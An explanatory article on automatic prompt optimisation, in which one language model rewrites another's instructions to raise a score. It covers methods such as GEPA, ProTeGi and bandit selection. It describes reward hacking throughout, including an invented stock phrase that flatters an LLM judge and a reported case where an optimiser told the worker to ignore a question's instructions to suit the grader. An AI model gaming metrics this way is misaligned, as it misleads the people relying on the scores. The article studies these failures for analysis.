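# Agents that optimise prompts for other models, and how they come to game the score

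## What it means for one model to write another model's prompts

Prompt optimisation is the automatic rewriting of a language model's instructions to raise its score on some measure of its work. Usually, one model does a task, a second model reads the results and rewrites the first model's instructions, and a program keeps whichever version scores best. Engineers have applied it to reviewing contracts, answering questions from collections of documents and grading code. It can also produce instructions that raise the score without improving the work.

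### Prompts and system prompts

A prompt is the text a person or program gives a language model before the model answers. *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a prompt into an instruction, which describes the task, and optional examples, which pair inputs with correct outputs. A prompt for sorting mail might have one sentence naming the folders, followed by three emails, each labelled with the correct folder.

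A system prompt is the part of a prompt that an application's operator writes once and that precedes whatever each user types. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the company's Claude apps start every conversation with one, which supplies current information, such as the company's present models and products, and encourages habits such as discussing topics factually. OpenAI (2024), in an early version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, sorted messages by author: "platform" messages come from OpenAI, "developer" messages (formerly "system") from whoever built the application, and "user" messages from the person using it. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company states that it wants its models to follow a chain of command that includes instructions from all three. Prompt optimisers mostly rewrite the developer messages.

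Rewriting a prompt changes a model's input but not its weights, the billions of numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. A language model takes the text so far and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the cycle. Because the prompt is part of that text, a new sentence in it can change the probabilities of every token that follows. Companies also train their models to follow instructions, which makes the effect of an instruction large.

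A prompt's effect is hard to predict in detail. Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques* that two prompts with nearly the same meaning can perform differently, and that wording, order and formatting all matter in unpredictable ways. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from April 2026, when the company added a system-prompt line to make its coding tool less wordy. The line capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final answers at 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After users complained of worse results, engineers deleted lines of the prompt one at a time, measured each version on a broader set of tests, and found that this line lowered the score on one of them by 3%. People wrote that line with a sensible aim, whereas an optimiser tries many such lines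 with only the score to guide it.

### The loop

The *worker* is the model that does the task. Some papers call it the executor, target or student. The *optimiser* proposes new instructions for the worker, and can be a single call to a language model, an agent with tools, or an algorithm that recombines phrases.

1. Run the worker. The *harness*, the code around the model, puts the current prompt and one task into the worker's input, runs any tools the worker calls and extracts its answer. One such run on one task is a *rollout*.
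2. Score the outputs. A *metric* turns each answer into a number. It may check the answer against a known correct one, count the software tests that pass, or take the grade of an *LLM judge*, which is a language model that grades another model's output.
3. Propose a new prompt. The optimiser receives the current prompt with a batch of failures and writes a revision. Many optimisers first explain in words what went wrong, a step known as *reflection*.
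4. Keep or reject. The harness runs the worker under the new prompt and compares scores. If the score has risen, the new prompt replaces the old one; otherwise the old one stays.

The worker's runs through the tasks form the *inner loop*, and the cycle that changes its instructions between rounds is the *outer loop*. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), which describes a general-purpose coding assistant, treats this outer loop as the template that all these methods share, with the language model producing the variation that comes from random mutation in older search algorithms. The best prompt is the one with the highest score among all possible texts, but there are far too many to test them all. As Ramnath and colleagues explain, every method therefore tries a limited number of candidates and finds an approximate answer.

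*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a small version of this loop. The experiment took 100, 200 or 300 examples and split them in half. The optimiser read the failures from one half, and the experiment used the other half to choose the best revision. The loop ran for at most three rounds. The experiment then used a separate test set once, to score the winning prompt. A test set like this, which the optimiser never sees, is called a *held-out set*.

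Even simple loops handle step 4 differently. In *From Monolithic to Modular* (2026), the prompt stays unchanged unless the best new candidate improves the score. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a field report on running such loops for months on contracts, compliance rules and code quality, keeps a change if the score rises or stays the same. In one of Wahi's runs on 100 cases, the models that diagnosed failures, drafted the change and reviewed it used about 15,000 tokens, while running the evaluation used about 45 million. That is one run on one company's system, and Wahi treats the ratio as an order of magnitude. Still, a loop of this kind spends nearly all its tokens on measurement, so a mistake in the metric undermines most of the work it does.

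### One round on a hundred emails

This example and its numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism. A shop wants each customer email sorted into one of four folders: Billing, Returns, Faults or Cancellations. The worker model reads an email, names a folder and gives a one-line reason. Its starting prompt is a single sentence that lists the folders and asks it to choose one. An LLM judge reads the email, the folder and the reason, marks the result pass or fail and adds a short comment. Out of 100 results, the judge passes 62.

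The optimiser reads the 38 failures. In 15 of them, a customer had cancelled a subscription and then found another charge on their card. The worker chose Cancellations, but the judge's comments indicate Billing. The optimiser adds a rule to choose Billing if the customer disputes a charge, even if the email also mentions a cancellation. The harness runs all 100 emails again. Twelve of the 15 now pass, but three emails that used to pass now fail because the customer briefly mentions a charge while asking to cancel. The score rises to 62 + 12 − 3 = 71, so the program keeps the new prompt. In the next round, the optimiser adds a rule about damaged parcels. The score falls to 68, so the program discards that rule and starts the third round from the prompt that scored 71.

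The notation for this comes from Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a theoretical companion to the field report with no new experiments on language models. Write x for an input (an email), y for an output (a folder and a reason), p for the prompt and q₀ for the model with its weights frozen. The worker under prompt p is then

π_p(y|x) = q₀(y|p,x),

the probability of output y when the model has both the prompt and the email in front of it. The symbol π stands for *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs. Changing p gives a different policy from the same q₀.

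Two rewards go with it. R(x,y) is how good the output is by the standard people care about, and R̂(x,y) is the score the metric gives it. Averaged over the inputs the worker will meet and the outputs it will produce, they become

J(π) = E[R(x,y)] and Ĵ(π) = E[R̂(x,y)].

J is expected *task quality* and Ĵ is the expected metric score. For the shop, J is the chance that the next email lands in the correct folder, and Ĵ is the chance that the judge passes it. The difference Ĵ − J is the *proxy gap*. It is meaningful only when both rewards use the same scale.

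The optimiser is given only a prompt's mean score on the examples at hand, not either of these quantities. *Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization* (2026) writes this mean as Ŝ(p,D), for prompt p and dataset D. For the shop's first prompt, Ŝ is 0.62. Task quality is even harder to measure. Wahi calls the true reward an idealisation that researchers approximate with independent tests or expert review, either of which can be wrong, and asks that studies state what their independent check measures.

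### Overfitting and reward hacking

Ŝ can also rise for bad reasons. Suppose that instead of the rule about disputed charges, the optimiser writes into the prompt a list of the failed emails it has read, each with the folder that the judge's comment pointed to. The message from the customer with the broken kettle, for example, goes to Returns. The score on those 100 emails jumps, but the list doesn't help with other emails. This is *overfitting*, a gain on the examples used for optimisation that does not appear on new ones.

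Suppose the optimiser instead tells the worker to end every reason with the words "in line with company filing policy", and the judge, because of some quirk in its training, passes more answers that contain the phrase. The emails go into the same folders as before, but the judge's score rises on these emails and on any others the shop tries. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the metric by exploiting its flaws, without a matching gain in task quality. The optimiser can do this without identifying the judge's weakness, simply by trying phrases and keeping those that score higher.

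In the table, which is also constructed, the shop's clerks check the folders on 100 new emails by hand.

| Prompt | Judge's passes on the 100 emails used | Judge's passes on 100 new emails | Correct folders on the new emails, by the clerks' count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting sentence | 62 | 61 | 60 |
| Rule about disputed charges | 71 | 70 | 69 |
| List of failed emails with their folders | 97 | 61 | 60 |
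| Stock phrase in every reason | 84 | 83 | 60 |

A pass rate measured on 100 emails has a standard error of about five points, so the one-point differences mean nothing, but the large ones are meaningful. For the list, Ŝ (first column) is far above Ĵ (second column), which has not changed. For the stock phrase, Ĵ has risen by about 22 points, but J (third column) is lower than Ĵ.

The two faults therefore need different checks. Wahi's field report describes a warning that fires when the score rises on the optimiser's own examples but not on held-out examples. The list of emails would trigger that warning, but the stock phrase would not, because the same judge marks both sets. Conversely, clerks who rechecked only the original 100 emails would expose the phrase at once but find almost nothing wrong with the list, because its folders are right for those emails. Wahi's general point is that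 new inputs and new evaluators supply different kinds of independence.

Writers define reward hacking differently. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan University survey, cites a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues from 2022, under which hacking occurs when optimising the imperfect score lowers expected true reward. By that definition the stock phrase would not count, since the clerks' figure stays at 60. Wahi treats a rising score with falling quality as a sign of the problem, but allows that an exploit may leave quality unchanged. This wider sense is more useful for prompts, because an added phrase often makes the score inaccurate without making the work worse.

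An exact-match metric comparing the chosen folder with a clerk's label would have ignored the phrase. People use LLM judges because much of what they want from a model, such as a faithful summary or a sensible contract comment, has no such label. Wahi thinks these judges are the only option that scales for such work. But Wang and colleagues point out in their survey that when an AI judge replaces human raters, the target becomes another model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots.

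### Why people change the prompt and leave the weights alone

A prompt optimiser only needs to send text to the worker and read the text it returns. The obvious alternative, training the worker further on the task, requires access to its weights. Customers often don't have that access, because the strongest models are available only through a paid text interface.

Where training is possible, it takes more resources than prompt search. *promptolution* (2025), which presents a software library for prompt optimisation, describes fine-tuning as expensive and in need of a lot of data, and prompt search as a lighter alternative or a supplement. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares its prompt optimiser with 24,000 rollouts of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts weights. Across six tasks on Qwen3 8B, a small open model, the prompt optimiser did better by 6% on average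 and used up to 35 times fewer rollouts. These figures come from the optimiser's own developers, and Wahi cites later comparisons in which reinforcement learning wins on some tasks. The saving in rollouts is the stronger part of the argument, since each rollout may involve slow or expensive tools.

Anyone can read a prompt, so a reviewer can see that an optimiser has added a list of customers or an odd phrase. Nobody can see such a change by looking at a model's weights. Reading a prompt doesn't always reveal its effects, though. The meaning of the Claude Code line was plain, but its effect on coding was not. A prompt also applies to every later input, so one bad instruction in a shared prompt spoils a whole class of answers rather than just one.

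A harmful prompt change is easy to undo. An engineer can restore the previous text or delete a single line, whereas a company that goes back to older weights loses everything the model learned in the newer training. Anthropic, for example, added a length limit to a prompt on 16 April and removed it on 20 April.

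## How an optimiser writes a new prompt

The proposal step is usually one request to a language model, containing the current prompt, some evidence of how well it works and an instruction to write a better one. Methods differ mainly in the evidence, which may be solved examples of the task, earlier prompts with their scores, a written diagnosis of recent failures, or a full record of what the worker did. The model returns new instructions, sometimes with worked examples.

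### Early methods

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which can start without any prompt. APE gives a model a few inputs with their correct outputs and asks which instruction could have produced them. Given three sorted emails from the shop, the model might guess "choose the team that should reply". APE collects many such guesses, scores each one on the task and keeps the best. It can then ask the model to reword the winners and score those versions too. APE's instructions matched or beat those written by human annotators on all 24 tasks in one test set, and on 17 of 21 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. However, APE uses the scores only to filter the guesses, not to help the model write new ones.

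In OPRO, a method from 2023, the optimiser sees a list of earlier prompts with their scores and has to write a better one (Zhou and Cheng, 2026, *What Should the Reflector See?*). If prompts that ask for careful checking are near the top of the list, the optimiser can write another of that kind. The request can also include sample problems from the task, but it leaves out the worker's mistakes on them, so the optimiser has to infer from the scores why one prompt did better than another.

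ProTeGi, the method in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023), revises a prompt mainly on the evidence of its mistakes. A model reads examples that the prompt got wrong, writes a criticism of the prompt, and then edits the prompt to address the criticism. Pryzant and colleagues call the criticism a "textual gradient". In weight training, a gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction in which to change each weight to reduce the error. In ProTeGi, the direction is a sentence such as "the prompt does not cover emails that raise two problems". The model writes this sentence rather than calculating it from the error, so even a small edit that follows it may make the score worse. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) disputes the comparison.

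ProTeGi also uses beam search, which keeps several prompts at once. In each round, it expands every prompt in the current set into many new candidates, scores them all and carries a fixed number of the best into the next round. After the last round, it returns the highest-scoring prompt.

Two other methods from the same period, EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder, borrow from genetic algorithms. They keep a population of prompts and use a language model to produce new ones, either by rewriting one prompt (mutation) or by combining two (crossover). If one of the shop's prompts has a good rule about disputed charges and another has a good rule about damaged parcels, crossover may yield a prompt with both. Promptbreeder also evolves the instructions that tell the model how to mutate prompts. Both methods select prompts by score, and the model can write new ones without information about why earlier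 ones failed.

All of these methods suit a single prompt, but many applications chain several calls to a model. One may write a search query, another summarise the results and a third answer. DSPy, a programming framework, treats each call as a module with its own prompt. It runs the whole program on training questions, and where the final answer is right, it keeps what each module read and wrote as worked examples for that module. MIPRO, an optimiser built on DSPy, searches over instructions and examples together. In the version that Agrawal and colleagues tested, MIPROv2, a model proposes 18 candidate instructions and the optimiser collects 18 sets of examples. Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method, then predicts from past trials which untried combination is likely to score well, and the optimiser tests that one next.

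TextGrad, published in *Nature* in 2025, extends ProTeGi's written criticism to such chains. A model criticises the final answer, then comments on how the previous step's output should have differed, and continues back to the first prompt. This follows the order of backpropagation, which calculates a neural network's gradients layer by layer from the last to the first.

### How GEPA works

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, combines written criticism, a population of prompts and separate modules. Agrawal and colleagues first posted the paper in July 2025 and presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. They tested GEPA on a system that answers questions from Wikipedia. The system searches with the user's question, then one module summarises the results and another writes a second query to find what is still missing.

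The user supplies such a system with simple starting prompts, a set of training examples, a metric and a limit on rollouts. GEPA splits the examples into a feedback set, which the optimiser may read, and a Pareto set, which it uses only for scoring. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent from the pool of candidates. A candidate is a full set of prompts for the system, and at first the pool holds only the starting one.
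2. Choose one module to improve. GEPA takes the modules in turn.
3. Run the system on a small batch from the feedback set, three examples in the published experiments. The harness records the trace: what the module read, how it reasoned and what it wrote.
4. Collect written feedback. A feedback function returns the score together with text that explains it. For the Wikipedia questions, the text lists the relevant documents that the system has not yet found.
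5. Reflect. A language model receives the module's current prompt, the three traces and the feedback, and writes a complete new prompt for that module.
6. Run the changed system on the same three examples. If the average score has not risen, discard the new candidate.
7. Score a successful candidate on every example in the Pareto set, record each result and add the candidate to the pool.

When the rollouts run out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the Pareto set. Step 6 is a weak test, because one lucky answer out of three can let a useless prompt through, but step 7 uses far more examples to check each prompt that passes.

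The short request in step 5 instructs the model to infer a detailed description of the task from the inputs, then read the worker's answers with the feedback. The model should copy any niche facts about the subject into the new instruction, because "a lot of it may not be available to the assistant in the future". It should also include any strategy the worker used that would work generally.

One starting prompt in the Wikipedia system was a single line telling the module to write a query from the question and a summary. GEPA turned it into about a page. The new prompt explains that the first search usually covers only one of the things the question is about, and that the missing document often concerns something broader. Its example is a summary that gives the population of a small parish when the question asks about the whole region, and the query it suggests is "Madeira archipelago population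 in 2011". That detail very probably comes from a training question, since the request in step 5 asks the model to save such facts.

Step 1 uses the Pareto set because a program that always chose the candidate with the best average as parent would use its whole budget on variations of one idea. GEPA instead considers each example separately. Suppose the pool holds three prompts for the shop and the Pareto set holds four emails.

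| Prompt | Email 1 | Email 2 | Email 3 | Email 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

For each email, the program finds the highest score and lists every prompt that reaches it. A has the highest score on the first three emails, B on the first and C on the fourth. The program drops B, because A does at least as well on every email and better on some. It then picks A or C at random, weighted by the number of emails on which each is best, so A has a three in four chance of becoming the parent. C has a poor average, but it is the only prompt that handles the fourth email, and its descendants may keep that ability while improving on the others.

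Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule by replacing it with the greedy one. On Qwen3 8B, the greedy version averaged 54.9 out of 100 across four tasks, and the Pareto version averaged 61.3. On one of the tasks, the greedy version scored 30.4, below the 36.9 the model scored with its starting prompt.

A variant called GEPA+Merge adds crossover. The program looks for two candidates that share an ancestor, score at least as well as that ancestor, and have improved different modules. For example, one line of descent may have a better query writer and the other a better summariser. The program copies the ancestor and installs both improvements. If both lines changed the same module, it takes the version from the higher-scoring candidate. Merging doesn't require a language model to write anything, and the experiments allowed at most five merges per run.

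### GEPA's results

The first version of the paper reports results on four tasks. HotpotQA has questions that need facts from several Wikipedia documents. In HoVer, the system must find every document needed to check a claim. IFBench measures how well a model follows exact constraints, such as using a word at least three times. In PUPA, a trusted model rewrites a user's request before passing it to an untrusted one, and the score rewards good answers and penalises leaked personal details. The February 2026 revision adds two sets of mathematics questions, one from AIME-2025, a school competition, and one from LiveBench, a benchmark whose maintainers regularly add new questions.

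Agrawal and colleagues used two worker models, Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. They compared GEPA with MIPROv2 on both, and with GRPO only on Qwen3 8B, whose weights they could change. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, scores them and adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. Each GRPO run took 500 steps of 48 rollouts, or 24,000 in total. On each task, GEPA's rollout limit was within about 10% of the number MIPROv2 had used.

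The table gives test scores for Qwen3 8B from the first version, on the four tasks that both versions share.

| Task | Starting prompts | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,438 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 678 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 6,858 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,157 |
| Average | 48.9 | 51.1 | 55.1 | 61.3 | |

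In the paper's first version, GEPA leads GRPO by about 10 points on average, which the summary reports as "10%". The revised version adds two mathematics tasks, which lowers the average lead to 6%, and GRPO does better than GEPA on AIME-2025. That test has only 30 problems, each repeated five times, so a single problem is worth more than three points. Still, the result looks less general than it did at first. GEPA's largest leads are on tasks where the system has to learn how a particular search pipeline behaves, which an instruction can describe. An instruction may help less with competition mathematics, where the worker mostly needs skill.

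GEPA's 35-fold saving in rollouts comes from IFBench alone. Its lead over GRPO there was 2.7 points on 294 test prompts, which is small enough to be chance. On HotpotQA and HoVer, where GEPA's lead was large, it used a quarter to a third as many rollouts as GRPO.

GRPO also did badly in these runs, gaining one point on HotpotQA and losing one on IFBench after 24,000 rollouts. Agrawal and colleagues tried several settings by hand and used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and takes less compute. The revision adds a run that trained all the weights on a shorter version of HoVer, and the gap was similar. The experiments therefore show that GEPA beat these particular GRPO runs, but a team that specialises in reinforcement learning might get more out of the same number of rollouts.

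The comparison with MIPROv2 is cleaner, since both methods write prompts on the same budget. GEPA scored higher on all four tasks with both workers, by an average of 6.2 points on Qwen3 8B and 7.3 on GPT-4.1 mini. The lead of over 10% given in the first version's summary is the largest on any single task. Merging raised GEPA's average on GPT-4.1 mini from 67.0 to 68.7 but lowered it on Qwen3 8B from 61.3 to 57.6, and on IFBench the merged version scored 28.2, well below the starting prompt. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the drop to how they divided the budget between rewriting and merging, which they had not adjusted for the smaller model.

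The optimiser wrote very little in these runs. According to the revised version, GEPA made 64 reflection calls for HotpotQA on Qwen3 8B and 17 for IFBench. On HotpotQA, only 737 of its 6,438 rollouts supplied traces for the optimiser to learn from, and almost all the others were used to score candidates. A single rewrite can account for most of the improvement. On PUPA, the first rewrite raised the score from the starting prompt's 82.3 to 91.0, and later ones raised it to about 94.7.

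### Why written feedback helps

A pass or fail on one example is one bit of information. If the worker puts an email in the wrong folder, an optimiser that gets only the score has to guess the cause and run more rollouts to test the guess. The prompt may be unclear about cancellations, for example, or the email may be in French. The comment "the customer disputes a charge, so the folder is Billing" rules out nearly all the possible causes. The optimiser can act on the comment immediately because it learned in training what a disputed charge is.

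Agrawal and colleagues point out that a metric often produces such text and then discards it. A program that grades code compiles it, runs it and collects error messages before reducing everything to a number, and GEPA passes those messages to the reflecting model. In their preliminary results on NPUEval, a benchmark of code for a specialised AMD processor, an agent built on GPT-4o scored 4.25% with a simple prompt and 26.85% with GEPA's. The new prompt addresses the kinds of mistakes that a compiler's error message identifies and a failing score doesn't. It tells the worker to leave out a particular header file and warns it not to call an exponential function that the processor's library may lack.

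The same feedback complicates the comparison with GRPO. On HotpotQA, GEPA's feedback lists documents the system should have found, which is part of the answer key, while GRPO received only the final score. GEPA's lead could therefore come from its method or from the extra information. Running GEPA with the score but no feedback text, and changing nothing else, would separate these explanations. The GEPA variants compared in the paper use different rules for choosing parents but receive the same feedback.

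### What the reflecting model should see

In a September 2026 preprint, Zhou and Cheng of Pennsylvania State University kept the search procedure fixed and varied what the optimiser reads, to test whether reading the worker's runs helps and which runs help most. The study does not settle the question about GEPA, because none of its conditions removes the text while keeping the score.

Zhou and Cheng used one small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, as both worker and optimiser on five datasets. Two of these, the LiveBench questions and OlympiadBench, contain competition mathematics. The others are HotpotQA, IFBench and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each search ran for 20 rounds. In each round, the parent prompt answered 20 training examples, the program drew five groups of three from the results, and the optimiser wrote one new prompt for each group. In most conditions, the program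 then ran each new prompt on its own group of three, kept the best of those that beat the parent, and scored it on a separate calibration set, which serves the same purpose as GEPA's Pareto set. After the last round, the program returned the prompt with the highest calibration score, and Zhou and Cheng measured it three times on a held-out test set.

The table lists the nine conditions. The starting prompts averaged 45.9% on the test sets. The last column uses the study's figures for the four datasets other than LiveBench.

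| Condition | What the optimiser reads, or how the program chooses | Average gain on five datasets (points) | Average gain on four, without LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures-only | Three failures | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| Balanced-mix | Failures and successes in near-equal numbers | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| Alternating | Random results in half the calls, none in the other half | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| With-knowledge | Random results, with a request to record facts about the subject | 4.6 | 2.6 |
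| No-examples+Val | No results, only the task description and current prompt | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| No-knowledge | Random results, with a ban on recording facts about the subject | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| Natural-mix | Random results | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| LLM-judge | Random results, and a model picks the best new prompt | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| No-examples | No results, and no test on three examples | 1.4 | 0.0 |

The most direct comparison for reflection is between Natural-mix and No-examples+Val. Both test each new prompt on three examples, but only in Natural-mix does the optimiser see any of the worker's answers. Natural-mix scored 0.8 points lower on average, though it was ahead on three datasets and behind on two. An optimiser that saw no answers and reasoned from the task description therefore did about as well as one that read random results.

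Small differences in the table mean little. On HotpotQA, six of the nine conditions ended with the starting prompt unchanged, yet their test scores ranged from 36.2% to 37.6%. Zhou and Cheng ran each combination of condition and dataset only once, so nobody knows how much the results of a second search would differ. They warn against treating the results as a general ranking, and they note that results from using one model in both roles may not hold for other pairs.

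The large gains come from LiveBench, where Failures-only raised the score by 33.7 points, from 34.0% to 67.7%, and Balanced-mix raised it by 28.2. No other condition gained as much as 14 points. When LiveBench is excluded, Failures-only drops from first place to sixth. Zhou and Cheng suggest that prompts written from failures may improve reusable reasoning procedures, but they say their data do not establish this.

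The final prompts, which the study includes in full, suggest a different explanation. Some LiveBench questions ask the worker to write the letter of the correct option five times. The study's automatic check accepted a single letter and marked the repeated letter wrong. In the Failures-only prompt, the optimiser called the request for five letters "a human-readable instruction" and told the worker to ignore it in the final boxed answer. In the Balanced-mix prompt, it repeated the check's feedback that the worker answered "EEEEE" when the correct answer was "E", and concluded that the grading program probably reads only what is inside the box. The final No-knowledge and LLM-judge prompts told the worker to repeat the letter as the question asked, and those conditions gained 10.5 and 8.5 points.

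Formatting probably doesn't explain all of the gain, since the Failures-only prompt also tells the worker to finish before it runs out of tokens, and the harness counted answers that hit the limit as failures. No experiment in the study separates these effects from better mathematics. But if formatting explains much of the gain, the largest improvement in the study came largely from learning how the grader works, since a worker that follows the new prompt scores higher by disobeying the question's instructions. The optimiser could learn this because it had written feedback. From a score of zero alone, it could not have known that the letter was right and the repetition wrong.

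Researchers have also worried that an optimiser that reads only failures will break cases the old prompt handled. An earlier method, StraGo, tried to prevent this by including successes, but Zhou and Cheng found that including them did not reliably protect solved cases. On LiveBench, 7.5% of test examples went from right to wrong with the Failures-only prompt and 25.0% with the Balanced-mix prompt. On IFBench the order reversed, with 19.2% for Failures-only and 11.5% for Balanced-mix.

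The results on subject knowledge are just as uneven. GEPA asks for niche facts in its reflection request, and the With-knowledge condition does much the same. With-knowledge beat No-knowledge by 6.2 points on HotpotQA but lost by 2.2 on OlympiadBench, and its average lead was 0.9. Facts may be worth recording when new questions draw on them again, as the shop's emails would with rules about products, but a formula from one olympiad problem seldom helps with the next.

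Testing the new prompts helped more consistently than any choice of evidence. No-examples sent its first new prompt straight to the calibration set. No-examples+Val wrote five, tried each on three examples and sent one on only if it beat its parent. No-examples+Val scored higher on all five datasets, by 3.1 points on average, although the 0.9-point difference on HotpotQA is noise because both ended with the starting prompt. Even with such tests, the calibration scores overstated the gains. Across all 45 runs, prompts gained 6.5 points on the calibration sets and 4.5 on the test sets. The difference was largest on IFBench, where the average gain was 10.7 points on the calibration set and 2.9 on the test set.

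## How an optimiser decides which prompts to keep

Once the optimiser has written some new prompts, the program scores them to identify the better ones. Scoring N prompts on m cases each takes N × m rollouts, so a budget of 1,500 covers thirty prompts on 50 cases or five prompts on 300. Every selection method is a compromise between testing more prompts, which gives the search more ideas to choose from, and using more cases per prompt, which makes the scores more reliable.

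### Training, validation and test sets

Developers usually divide their examples into three parts. The optimiser learns from mistakes on the *training set*, the program uses the *validation set* to choose among the new prompts, and the developers score the chosen prompt once on the held-out *test set*.

Validation catches overfitting such as the shop's list of failed emails. But the chosen prompt's validation score is also too favourable, because the program chose the prompt for that score. The test set played no part in writing or choosing the prompt, so the test score is a fair estimate of how the metric will rate the prompt on new cases. GEPA's Pareto set is a validation set, because GEPA uses it to choose prompts.

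### Scoring on small batches

On a pass-or-fail metric, if a worker passes a fraction a of all cases, the standard deviation of its score on one case is σ = √(a(1−a)), which is 0.46 when a is 70%. The standard error of its average over m cases is σ/√m, so halving the error takes four times as many cases.

In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put σ, the standard deviation of the score on a single question, at about 0.48 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. The average score on a batch of ten questions therefore has a standard error of about 15 points. If a rewrite raises the worker's true average score by five points and the program scores the old and new prompts on separate batches of ten, the better prompt will look worse about four times in ten.

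The optimiser BudgetAPO sets the batch size for each task. It runs the starting prompt on 16 cases to estimate σ, the standard deviation of the scores, then uses a batch of (σ/τ)² cases, with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 30. Here τ is the standard error it aims for, 10 points by default. SuperGPQA gets about 23 cases, and a task with steadier scores gets 10. With 250 rollouts and two new prompts per round, a batch of 10 allows 11 rounds, but a batch of 25 allows only four.

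BudgetAPO draws its batch once and scores every prompt on it. If the worker fails a question under both of two prompts, that question lowers both scores equally and does not affect the difference between them. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, reusing the batch added 1.4 points to the final result. On new cases, the prompt that BudgetAPO selected beat the average of all the candidates it had tried by a median of 1.7 points, which directly measures the benefit of selection.

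### Greedy choice, beam search and bandits

Greedy selection, which always continues from the highest-scoring prompt, takes little compute, but a lucky score can block later progress. If a prompt with a true accuracy of 70% happens to score 80%, a later prompt with a true accuracy of 75% will probably score lower, and the program will discard it.

*SIPDO* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule. A second model invents test cases of increasing difficulty, and the program accepts a revision only if the worker still solves every earlier case. This guards against revisions that break old successes, but the rule is hard to meet when the worker's answers vary from run to run. A prompt that solves each case 98% of the time will solve 50 in a row only about 36% of the time.

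Beam search, which ProTeGi uses, keeps several prompts after each round, so one lucky score does less damage. It also takes more rollouts. Scoring eight variants of each of four prompts on 50 cases takes 1,600 rollouts per round. *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025) used a small search, with two prompts per round and two rounds. On reasoning tasks, accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.80 on the examples that guided the search and from 0.20 to 0.50 on the test set.

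Bandit methods save rollouts by using few of them on prompts that look bad. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", whose odds a gambler can learn only by playing. TRIPLE, which Shi and colleagues published in 2024, treats prompt selection as finding the best machine with a fixed number of plays. One algorithm for this is successive halving. With 32 prompts and 1,600 rollouts, it runs every prompt on 10 cases, keeps the better half, runs those 16 on 20 new cases, and continues with 8, 4 and 2 prompts, doubling the number of cases each time. Each round uses 320 rollouts. By the end, the last two prompts have each been run on 310 cases, compared with 50 if the rollouts had been divided equally among all 32.

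The first cut is the weak point because it rests on only ten cases. If one prompt is truly 80% accurate and the other 31 are 70% accurate, the first round eliminates the best one a little over a fifth of the time. The method also needs several hundred different cases, and many teams have only a few dozen. The CAPO optimiser instead uses racing, which drops a prompt as soon as it falls clearly behind rather than on a fixed schedule.

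### Stopping, and budgets that are too small

Most loops stop after a fixed number of rounds or when they run out of rollouts. BudgetAPO stops when the remaining budget no longer covers a full round, and SIPDO stops when no errors remain or it reaches a cap. Stopping early often gives up little improvement. In *RLPE* (2026), several models revised an existing prompt after reading runs made with it. One model gained 9 points on a planning test where its starting prompts were weak, but no other gain on any benchmark exceeded 3 points.

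A budget can also be too small for a method to work at all. GEPA can use several hundred rollouts on its first pass over the validation set. When Liu and colleagues capped every method at 250 rollouts, GEPA returned its starting prompt unchanged in 86% of 105 runs, compared with 13% for BudgetAPO. BudgetAPO scored 63.5% on average, the next-best method 61.5% and the starting prompt 59.0%. The cap suits BudgetAPO, which its developers designed for small budgets, while GEPA's own experiments used hundreds or thousands of rollouts.

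Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, ran into the same minimum when they divided 64 rollouts equally among four parts of an agent's instructions (role, strategy, format rules and control rules, such as when to stop). Sixteen rollouts per part were too few to accept even one change, so all four parts stayed empty. Spending 32 rollouts on the control rules alone raised success on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, from 64.2% to 76.1%. The size of this gain is uncertain, because they singled out the control rules for having the largest of four gains on the same 134 tasks. When they spent all 64 rollouts on the control rules, success was 72.4%, a gain that could be chance (p = 0.07). On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, the optimiser accepted no changes even with the whole budget on one part.

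### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose a program has thirty prompts, and the worker is right on exactly 70% of all possible cases under every one of them. The program scores each prompt on its own 50 cases. A prompt's score is its true accuracy plus an error from the luck of the draw, and that error averages zero. Its standard deviation is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.065,

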